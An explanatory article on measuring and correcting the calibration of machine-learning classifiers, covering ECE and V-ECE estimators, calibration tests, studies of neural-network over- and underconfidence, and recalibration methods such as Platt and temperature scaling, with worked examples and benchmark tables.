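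1. Split the test cases at random into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four of them. The default starts by rescaling all the log-odds by one factor and then corrects what remains with up to 100 small decision trees.
3. Apply the function to the fifth part. Where it raises the forecast, record $y-x$, and where it lowers the forecast, record $x-y$.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average everything recorded.

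In the example with 100 answers, suppose a function fitted on other data raises 0.55 and lowers 0.75 and 0.95. The recorded values add up to $(12-11)+(22.5-21)+(47.5-40)=10$, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.10. If the function wrongly lowers 0.55, the first term becomes $-1$ and the estimate falls to 0.08.

At each forecast, the expected value is $|x-\rho(x)|$ if the direction is right and $-|x-\rho(x)|$ if it is wrong. The average is therefore a *lower bound in expectation* on the true calibration error for any recalibration function chosen without using the outcomes it is tested on. ECE in effect uses those outcomes to choose the direction in each bin, so it always counts the gap as positive. For a calibrated bin of 100 forecasts at 0.5, the expected gap is 0.04 under ECE and zero under V-ECE.

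The bound holds on average over many data sets, so a single estimate can still be too high. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. This brings each such estimate closer to the true error, but the average can then slightly exceed the true error when the classifier is nearly calibrated.

Estimating the absolute distance requires only the direction of the correction, so even a crude recalibration function can work well. Mistakes in direction are most likely where the forecast is almost right, and there they have little effect on the estimate. The squared distance is harder to estimate because the function must also give the right value of $\rho$. The same procedure can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which are 0.09 and 0.01 in the example.

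To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose true calibration error was known. They took 344 real classifiers of tabular data, 176 of them with two classes. For each one, a separate model, TabICLv2, learned $\rho$ from other data. They treated the learned $\rho$ as the truth and drew new outcomes from it three times. The median true calibration error was only 0.012 for two classes and 0.057 for more than two, where the error is summed over the classes.

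A comparison on two-class problems covered V-ECE and 16 other estimators, seven of which were V-ECE with simpler recalibration functions. V-ECE was among the most accurate for both the absolute and the squared distance. For the absolute distance, a variant that used Beta calibration, a three-parameter recalibration function, was slightly but significantly better. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same outcomes were too high on at least about 70% of the data sets, and isotonic regression was too high on nearly all of them. Equal-count bins did somewhat better than equal-width bins.

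With more than two classes, V-ECE was significantly more accurate than all four alternatives. Three of these were again variants of V-ECE, so it was compared with only one earlier method, the kernel estimator, which almost always overestimated the error. Few other methods are available for comparison because binning whole probability vectors is impractical.

V-ECE is a lower bound, so it misses part of the error. Its median estimate of the absolute error was 84% of the true value for two classes and about 70% for more, but its median estimate of the squared error was less than half the true value. V-ECE takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 two-class cases on a laptop, while ECE takes less than a millisecond and the Beta variant takes a few milliseconds.

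A biased estimator can still rank models well if it overestimates all their calibration errors by similar amounts. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each data set, and V-ECE gave the best rankings for problems with many classes. For two-class problems with the absolute distance, smooth ECE and isotonic regression did better than V-ECE. The benchmark's ground truth includes TabICLv2's errors, and tabular classifiers may be miscalibrated in different ways from image or language models.

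### Testing whether a classifier is calibrated

A calibrated classifier can have a positive ECE by chance, so an ECE above zero is not in itself evidence of miscalibration. One can test whether the ECE is higher than a calibrated classifier would be likely to get by keeping the forecasts fixed, simulating new outcomes with those forecasts as the true probabilities, and recomputing the ECE, perhaps a thousand times. If the actual ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, that is evidence of miscalibration.

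Silva Filho and colleagues use Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts from 1920 to show the effect of bins. If each forecast is taken as the middle of its ten-point range, the ECE is 0.049 with ten or five bins and 0.032 with two. Most of the points on the reliability diagram lie above the diagonal, which suggests the forecasts were too low. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster making the same forecasts would have an expected ECE of about 0.086 with ten bins, so the record gives no reason to doubt Hallenbeck's calibration. It doesn't establish that the forecasts were calibrated either, because a forecaster who was 0.05 too low throughout would usually pass a test with so few cases.

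The same simulation can produce *consistency bands* for a reliability diagram, an idea Dimitriadis and colleagues take from Bröcker and Smith. These bands surround the diagonal and show where a calibrated forecaster's curve would usually lie. *Confidence bands* instead surround the estimated curve and show where the true $\rho$ is likely to be. Both assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on consecutive days.

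Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence. At a confidence of 0.55 it raises the error rate from 45% to 50%, but at 0.95 it doubles it from 5% to 10%. They prove that a data set with even one wrong answer can have an ECE below $1/n$ while the overconfidence, measured relative to the stated error rate, is as large as one likes. Their *calibrated size ratio* gives each wrong answer a value of $1/(1-\text{confidence})$ and each right answer zero, and averages over all $n$ answers. The expected value is 1 for a calibrated model, and higher values indicate overconfidence. Under calibration, the standard deviation is approximately

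$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{x_i}{1-x_i}}.$$

In the example the ratio is $(8/0.45+9/0.25+10/0.05)/100=2.54$, and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the ratio is 4.7 standard deviations above 1. Nearly all of the excess over 1 comes from the ten wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95. A calibrated model would make ten or more errors on the 50 answers with that confidence only about once in 6,300 tries.

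The test is quick and needs no bins, but a few very confident errors can dominate it, and it cannot handle a confidence of exactly 1. Underconfidence on some cases can also offset overconfidence on others. In small samples, the test flags calibrated models too often at strict thresholds. With 100 cases, the test statistic for calibrated models exceeded three standard deviations 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution.

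### What to report

An ECE of 0.02 is hard to interpret by itself because it might cover only the predicted class or every class separately, might come from ten bins or a hundred, and might be mostly sampling noise. A useful report includes the notion of calibration and the estimator, with its distance and its bins or bandwidth. It also includes the number of test cases, so that readers can judge the noise, and ideally the value expected for a calibrated model with the same forecasts.

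The ECE estimate also needs a confidence interval. Resampling the test cases with replacement and recomputing the ECE each time tends to give an interval that is too high, because resampling adds noise to that already in the sample, and noise raises the ECE. Intervals for the individual observed frequencies are safer. In the example, 40 right answers out of 50 give a 95% interval for accuracy of about 0.67 to 0.89, well below the stated confidence of 0.95.

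*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study of a program that screens tissue images, reports more measures than most papers do. It gives ECE and MCE with 15 equal-count bins, the Brier score with Murphy's three parts, and the slope and intercept of a logistic curve fitted to the log-odds of the forecasts. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and neither the slope nor the intercept depends on bins. The study calculates calibration separately for each held-out group of images before averaging, because overestimates in one group could otherwise hide underestimates in another.

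Every such report should include a proper score, because proper scores measure refinement error as well as calibration error. The model with 100 answers has a Brier score of 0.2035, of which 0.0125 is calibration error and 0.191 is refinement error. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.73 would have produced a better score, 0.197. Even perfect recalibration on these same answers would have improved on that constant by only 0.006.

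## How well calibrated neural networks are

The small neural networks of the early 2000s looked well calibrated, but the deep networks of the mid-2010s were overconfident. Since 2021, some image classifiers have been close to calibrated and others underconfident. The data and estimators also changed over this time, so some of these differences could come from how researchers measured calibration.

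### Small networks in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, such as telling the letters A to M from N to Z. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and tested it on 4,366 to 35,222 others.

Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 too rarely, and their reliability diagrams were S-shaped. Naive Bayes gave such probabilities too often because it treats every feature as independent evidence. If half of all patients are sick, and a symptom is three times as common among the sick as among the healthy, a patient with the symptom is sick with probability 0.75. But if the same symptom appears in the data under two names, naive Bayes counts it twice and gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

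The neural networks' diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and recalibration seemed to help a little on only one of the eight problems. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) had presented an earlier version of the study to the American Meteorological Society in January of the same year. It covered seven methods and about 2,000 models per problem, and neural networks were among the best calibrated there too.

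The diagrams make calibration look somewhat better than it was, because for each problem and method they show the model with the best calibration before or after correction. But the finding does not depend on them. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also recalibrated each model on 1,000 separate cases and compared its squared error and logarithmic loss on the test set before and after, which requires no bins. Recalibration greatly improved boosted trees and naive Bayes but made the neural networks slightly worse. Calibration error is the loss that the best recalibration would remove, so the networks must have had little of it.

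### Deep networks in 2017

Guo and colleagues found the reverse for the much larger networks that had become standard by 2017. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%, or 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, although it was more accurate. The same networks differed much less on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes:

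| Network | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 | 0.104 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, trained with random layers switched off | 0.041 | 0.127 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.165 |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two deep networks had ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative had an ECE of 0.066, so miscalibration also occurred with text and with only two classes. Networks had ECEs below 0.01 on two data sets, but their error rates there were only 2 to 3%, so there was little room for overconfidence.

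The CIFAR-100 result should hold under a different estimator. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins and 10,000 test images, so a calibrated network would have an ECE of only about 0.01 by chance. The deep ResNet was also overconfident on average. When a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, regardless of how the bins are chosen. Accuracy can't explain the result either, since a more accurate network usually has a lower ECE. The differences on CIFAR-10 are small enough that another estimator might rank some of the networks differently.

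### Why deep networks become overconfident

Guo and colleagues varied four features of the networks:

- **Depth.** They added layers to a ResNet while keeping 64 filters in each. ECE on CIFAR-100 grew substantially.
- **Width.** They fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters. ECE grew again.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training, which makes deep networks easier to train. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the other training settings.
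- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. For a 110-layer ResNet, increasing the penalty kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

They wrote that they could not claim causality. The experiments show that these features changed calibration in a few networks, but not why they did or whether they would in other designs.

They proposed a mechanism based on the logarithmic loss used in training. If a network gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.9 in a two-class problem, its loss is 0.105. Doubling the logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the probability to 0.988 and lowers the loss to 0.012. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, greater confidence always lowers the loss further. Larger networks reach this point more easily.

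On new images, some predictions are wrong and the extra confidence increases the loss. For example, if a network is right on 73% of test images and gives every prediction the same confidence, its average logarithmic loss for the event "the prediction is right" is 0.58 at a confidence of 0.73, 0.70 at 0.9 and 1.25 at 0.99, although the error rate is 27% in all three cases.

Guo and colleagues saw this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the test error and test loss both dropped. The test loss then rose as the network's probabilities got worse, even though the test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

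These curves need no bins, so the choice of ECE estimator cannot have produced them. However, they do not separate the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error most likely grew by more than refinement error fell, but refinement error could instead have risen somewhat too.

### Distorted and unfamiliar images

All these tests used new cases of the same kind as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested networks on data that differed from the training data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities.

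As the distortion increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse too. For example, a network with 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 92% might drop to 60% accuracy on blurred images while its average confidence drops only to 80%. Its overconfidence would then have grown from 2 to 20 percentage points.

Ovadia and colleagues recalibrated networks on undistorted images using temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. This kept the ECE low for mild distortions, but the ECE rose significantly for stronger ones, because a correction fitted to the overconfidence on undistorted images is too small for the greater overconfidence on strongly distorted ones.

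Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain the benefit, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium to high distortion.

The networks were also overconfident on images that belonged to none of their classes. With most training methods, networks trained on handwritten digits reported high confidence even when the test images showed letters. Every answer on those images is wrong, so any confidence above zero is miscalibrated.

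Later studies using other estimators, with 15 and with 100 equal-count bins, also found that calibration gets worse under distortion, at least for networks of this generation.

### Newer architectures in 2021

By 2021, some of the most accurate image classifiers did not use convolutions, which scan an image with small filters. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but with simpler layers. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, including ViT and MLP-Mixer, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

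Both families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. So was BiT, a family of ResNets trained on very large collections of images. Highly accurate networks can therefore be well calibrated too. In one comparison of two ViTs, the larger had a lower error rate than the smaller (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010).

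Errors this small are close to the limit of what the estimator can detect. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images and 100 equal-count bins, so each bin held 400 images. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected gap between accuracy and confidence of 0.016 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.004 at 0.99, so much of an ECE of 0.010 could be due to chance. This supports the conclusion that the ViTs were well calibrated, but it makes small differences between good models hard to interpret.

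After temperature scaling, the ECE of the BiT models was nearly linear in their error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. This happened because chance adds more to the ECE of a less accurate model. With 400 images in a bin, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy for a calibrated model is about 0.020 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.012 at 0.9. Using more bins increases this noise, which makes the more accurate models look better calibrated by comparison.

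Minderer and colleagues therefore looked at error rate and ECE together. The models that no other model beat on both measures were largely the same whichever ECE estimator they used. The Brier score and logarithmic loss also gave similar comparisons between families, even after statistical adjustment for error rate. But both scores include refinement error, which can differ between models with the same error rate, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

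### The dispute over causes

The 2017 explanation for poor calibration was that larger networks are more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues also found that, within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. But the differences between families were too large for size to explain. Changing a BiT model's size could not make it match a ViT in both accuracy and calibration.

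They then tested *pretraining*, in which a network learns from a large general collection before learning the final task. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one model the ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and for a larger one they were 0.027, 0.031 and 0.024. More data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

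Longer pretraining lowered one model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and slightly raised its ECE, from 0.019 to 0.028. Guo and colleagues' mechanism predicts a change in this direction.

Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between model families. They suggested that architecture was a major cause, and speculated that avoiding convolutions helps. The evidence is indirect, because the families differed in more than architecture. Also, before temperature scaling, the calibration of BiT, which uses convolutions, overlapped with that of ViT and MLP-Mixer. A direct test would train different architectures with the same data and settings.

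They also asked whether someone choosing between two models should prefer the more accurate or the better calibrated one. In their test, a user rejects a fixed share of the predictions, starting with the least confident, and incurs one penalty for each rejection and another for each error among the rest. One BiT model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another's but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%.

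However, this test cannot measure the value of calibration. Because the share of rejections is fixed, the result depends only on how a model ranks its predictions and how many are right. Lowering every confidence without changing their order would leave the result unchanged. Calibration matters when the user decides case by case, for example by rejecting any prediction with a confidence below 0.9.

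### Underconfident networks

One of the families in the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. It was also the only one trained with *label smoothing*, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, for example, 0.95. The ECE of these models fell as image distortion increased, because their accuracy dropped towards their overly low confidence. Minderer and colleagues did not count this as better calibration, since the same models were worse on clear images.

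Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same behaviour in the newer networks ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Their diagrams lay above the diagonal, so they were right more often than their confidence implied. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older ViT. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 77%.

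This difference is too large to be an artefact of the estimator. Hekler and colleagues used 15 equal-count bins with about 3,000 images each, and a calibrated bin of that size has an expected gap of at most 0.007. They also report that the Brier score, the logarithmic loss and other versions of ECE support their findings.

They then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. The ECE of the newer networks fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, which improved the calibration of the newer networks, which had been underconfident, and worsened that of the older ones, which had been overconfident.

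Recalibration can therefore make calibration worse on distorted images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of distortion. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth.

Both studies also used ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Selecting cases by their outcome can make even a calibrated forecaster look poorly calibrated, so the high ECE of a ResNet-50 on these photographs is partly a result of how they were selected. The selection affects networks of other designs less, because they make only some of the same mistakes.

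Hekler and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may be underconfident because of their architecture, their pretraining data, or training techniques such as altering the images or penalizing extreme outputs. They did not establish the cause, because they compared only six trained networks, which differed in several of these ways at once.

Their medical results also count against a simple explanation by architecture. They adapted four networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. The two with convolutions, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four tasks, the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues had suggested. The breast ultrasound result is uncertain because that collection has only 780 images. Even if all of them had been test images, a calibrated bin at a confidence of 0.9 would have had an expected gap of 0.03 by chance.

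### Where things stand now

As of late 2026, a network's age, size or accuracy is not enough to predict whether it is overconfident, underconfident or close to calibrated. The training method and data also matter, and studies of different tasks still find different patterns.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration under changes that occur in practice, such as a new mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Some started from random weights, and others from *foundation models*, large networks already trained on broad collections of images. Those built on foundation models were better calibrated on the changed data by both ECE and the Brier score, with or without recalibration. Based on a further test, the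 researchers attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than to size.

This is consistent with the finding that more pretraining left BiT's calibration unchanged, since that was measured on ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling. The models built on foundation models were also more accurate, which by itself can improve both measures, so some of the improvement may come from fewer mistakes rather than better estimates of when mistakes are likely.

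Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on data of the original kind. One would expect this if those methods mainly lower confidence. A user who does not know how much the data will change cannot choose one level of confidence that suits every case.

Overconfidence has not disappeared either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two older network designs on small pictures of clothing. The more accurate one, a version of VGG16, was markedly overconfident, and GoogLeNet was better calibrated. The study shows that the pattern of 2017 can still occur, but it covers too few networks and data sets to show how common the pattern is.

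The broadest recent evidence comes from *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which compares recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. It includes the uncorrected model as one of the options and gives each option a *winrate*, the average share of the other options that it beats on the Brier score. If a model is already well calibrated, most corrections will fit noise and the uncorrected model will do well.

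| Type of model | Winrate of the uncorrected model | Winrate of the best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Recent tabular neural networks, two classes | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Image classifiers, two classes | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Image classifiers, more than two classes | below 0.2 | close to 0.95 |

The two-class tabular problems are the closest modern equivalent of those in the 2005 study. On these problems, correcting the classical models, most of which are not neural networks, brought no consistent benefit. Correcting the recent neural networks helped more often, but several corrections still made them worse. These results fit the V-ECE benchmark, where most two-class tabular classifiers had little calibration error.

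Image classifiers nearly always improved after correction. This result does not depend on bins, because Berta and colleagues fitted each correction on separate data and compared Brier scores. But a winrate measures how often a correction helps, not by how much, and it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For example, an overconfident ResNet and an underconfident ConvNeXt would both lower the uncorrected model's winrate. The image benchmarks are also small, with 13 two-class and 20 multi-class combinations, and they mix networks from Guo and colleagues' time with the newer ones that Hekler and colleagues tested.

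## Correcting miscalibrated classifiers

DeGroot and Fienberg advised a listener to replace each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given. Recalibration applies this advice to a classifier. Their listener knew the frequencies, but an engineer has to estimate them from a *calibration set*, a few thousand labelled cases not used in training. The training cases are unsuitable because a large network may classify nearly all of them correctly, which makes even extreme confidence look justified.

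The engineer leaves the classifier unchanged, fits a function $g$ to the calibration set, and applies it to every later forecast $x$. Because a network's outputs rarely repeat, estimating $g(x)$ requires data from neighbouring forecasts, and the methods differ mainly in how they use those data.

### Bins and steps

*Histogram binning*, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, divides the forecasts into bins and replaces each one by the observed frequency in its bin:

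$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} y_i \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in bin } b.$$

The earlier model gave its 100 answers confidences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Binning with bins a tenth wide changes these to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Later answers with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 would both get 0.80, so binning creates ties. It can also reverse the order of two forecasts if, by chance, the event was rarer in the higher bin. Bayesian binning into quantiles relies less on any one choice of bins because it averages over many binnings, giving more weight to those that fit the calibration set better.

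*Isotonic regression* uses the same pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that produces a reliability curve without fixed bins. It never reverses the order of two forecasts, but it still creates ties, and its fitted probabilities can be far too extreme at the ends of the range. In the earlier example with five forecasts, the fitted values were 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new forecast of 0.7 lies between two forecasts with a fitted value of 1, so it becomes 1, and the logarithmic loss is infinite if the event does not happen.

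Two variants address these faults. *Centered isotonic regression* assigns each step's frequency to the average forecast in that step and draws straight lines in between. In the example, the pooled pair of 0.3 and 0.4 puts the value 0.5 at a forecast of 0.35, so a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.4. *Venn-Abers* calibration fits the isotonic curve twice for every new case, once as if its outcome were 0 and once as if it were 1. It combines the two resulting probabilities as

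$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which gives 0.64 if $p_0 = 0.6$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, and can never be exactly 0 or 1.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed a smooth function in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. For a classifier that does give probabilities, let $z = \ln\bigl(x/(1-x)\bigr)$ be the log-odds of its forecast. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ by minimizing the logarithmic loss on the calibration set, and outputs

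$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

The formula follows from an assumption about the log-odds. Suppose they have a normal distribution in each class, with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and the same variance $v$. By Bayes' theorem, the correct log-odds after seeing $z$ are

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \frac{(z-m_0)^2-(z-m_1)^2}{2v}.$$

The two $z^2$ terms cancel, leaving a straight line in $z$. For example, if the classes are equally common and have means of 4 and −4 and a shared variance of 16, the correct log-odds are $z/2$. A forecast of 0.98, which has log-odds of 4, should therefore have been 0.88. If the variances differ, the $z^2$ terms do not cancel, and the right correction is *quadratic scaling*, which adds a multiple of $z^2$ to $az + b$. *Beta calibration* instead adds flexibility by giving $\ln x$ and $\ln(1-x)$ separate multipliers.

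The intercept $b$ can correct errors that differ between the classes. The earlier dog-and-cat classifier always had a confidence of 0.8, but it was right for 90% of its dog predictions and 70% of its cat predictions. Platt scaling with $a = 1.10$ and $b = 0.67$ changes the confidence to 0.9 for dog predictions and 0.7 for cat predictions.

Some software applies the formula to $x$ itself instead of its log-odds. No choice of $a$ and $b$ then leaves the forecasts unchanged, so this version distorts a classifier that was already calibrated.

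### Temperature scaling

With more than two classes, the simplest correction divides all the logits by one fitted number $T$, the *temperature*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities change as follows:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
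| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfident networks, and one below 1 corrects underconfident networks. The best value minimizes the logarithmic loss on the calibration set. Guo and colleagues show that at this value the average logit of the true class equals the average of all the logits weighted by their temperature-scaled probabilities. Suppose 100 calibration images all have the logits 4, 2 and 0, and 67 belong to the first class, 24 to the second and 9 to the third. The average logit of the true class is $0.67 \times 4 + 0.24 \times 2 = 3.16$. The weighted average is 3.70 at a temperature of 1 and 3.15 at a temperature of 2, so the fitted temperature is close to 2.

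Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. If 9 of the images belonged to the second class and 24 to the third, the fitted temperature would be about 2.9 and the confidence 0.57, although the network would still be right 67% of the time. Temperature scaling also leaves the dog-and-cat classifier unchanged, because its overconfidence on cats and underconfidence on dogs cancel out.

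### Vector and matrix scaling

More flexible corrections can adjust each class differently. *Matrix scaling* replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ has one entry per class. Each new logit can depend on all the old ones, so the correction can, for example, lower the probability of "cat" when "dog" is also likely. *Vector scaling* requires $W$ to be diagonal, so each class has its own multiplier and offset.

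Two-class methods can also be extended to many classes by fitting a separate function for each class against the rest and rescaling their outputs to add up to 1.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Order of cases, two classes | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | one per bin | ties and possible reversals | can change |
| Isotonic regression | one per step | ties only | can change |
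| Platt scaling | 2 | kept if $a$ is positive | can change |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | kept | kept |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | kept if the multipliers are positive | can change |
| Matrix scaling | $K^2 + K$ | can change | can change |

Only temperature scaling is certain to leave accuracy unchanged, because it divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. Platt scaling can move a forecast across 0.5 and change the prediction, which may raise or lower accuracy.

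A correction leaves the refinement error unchanged if it never turns two different forecasts into the same one. Temperature scaling satisfies this condition for any number of classes, but with three or more it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, meaning the higher top probability. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0, and another has 0.89, 0.055 and 0.055. A temperature of 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, changes their confidences to 0.73 and 0.67.

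### What researchers believed in 2017

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on the deep networks they had found to be overconfident. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they fitted each method on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others:

| Method | ECE | Error rate | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
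| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all the top-label calibration error that ECE could detect, since an ECE of about 1% could be due to chance. It gave the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks in the study, but for none of the four text classifiers. It took a fraction of a second to fit.

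Vector scaling fitted almost the same multiplier to every class, so its extra parameters made little difference. Matrix scaling overfitted badly because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters, it reduced the calibration error of a network of the same design from 4.6% to 1.0%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional" and that simple models correct it best. Temperature scaling became the standard remedy.

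The table also shows that ECE can fall while a classifier makes more mistakes. Histogram binning removed most of the ECE, but the logarithmic score hardly improved and the network made a quarter more mistakes. On ImageNet, binning lowered the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 4.4% while its error rate rose from 22% to 48%.

### Ranking corrections by the loss they remove

Berta and colleagues built *CalArena*, their benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, because papers that tested the same method often disagreed about it. They ranked the corrections by *post-hoc improvement*, the fall in the Brier score on separate test cases:

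$$\Phi(g) = \text{Risk}(f) - \text{Risk}(g \circ f).$$

Splitting both risks into their two parts gives

$$\Phi(g) = \underbrace{\text{calibration error removed}}_{\text{gain}} - \underbrace{\text{refinement error added}}_{\text{cost}}.$$

No function of the forecasts can lower their refinement error, so a positive $\Phi$ means that calibration error fell by more than refinement error rose. Because the comparison uses the same classifier before and after recalibration, it doesn't require an estimate of the calibration error itself.

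Binning can score well on ECE but badly on this measure. For example, a classifier might predict a probability of 0.91 for half its cases and 0.99 for the other half, where the observed frequencies are 0.88 and 0.96.

| Correction | New forecasts | ECE, one bin from 0.9 to 1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 and 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.0729 |
| Histogram binning | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0 | 0.0736 |
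| Subtract 0.03 | 0.88 and 0.96 | 0 | 0.0720 |

Binning removes a calibration error (squared distance) of 0.0009 but adds 0.0016 to the refinement error, because the binned forecast no longer distinguishes the two groups. ECE measures only the improvement in calibration. ECE also suits binned forecasts because they take only a few values and their errors are unlikely to show up as anything but noise.

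The same thing happened in the benchmark. On 832 two-class problems with classical models for tabular data, equal-count binning reduced ECE more than any other method, by 0.024 on average. But it ranked last of 20 entries on the Brier score, behind even the uncorrected models, and made the average score 0.004 worse. Quadratic scaling ranked first on the Brier score but thirteenth on ECE.

The problem is worst on ImageNet. With ten equal-count bins per class, the top bin for "goldfish" contains a tenth of all images, but only about one image in a thousand shows a goldfish, so the new probability of "goldfish" before rescaling can hardly exceed 1%. An average image is in the top bin for a hundred classes, all with nearly the same probability. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points and the Brier score rose by 0.65, yet the ECE improved by 0.028.

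### Which corrections won

These methods had the highest winrates on the Brier score:

| Type of model | Best method or methods | Winrate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | spline, quadratic, Beta | about 0.6 |
| Recent tabular models, two classes | the same three | above 0.7 |
| Image classifiers, two classes | Platt scaling on log-odds | above 0.8 |
| Classical tabular models, more than two classes | structured matrix scaling | close to 0.7 |
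| Image classifiers, more than two classes | structured matrix scaling | close to 0.95 |
| ImageNet classifiers, 1,000 classes | ensemble temperature scaling | almost 1 |

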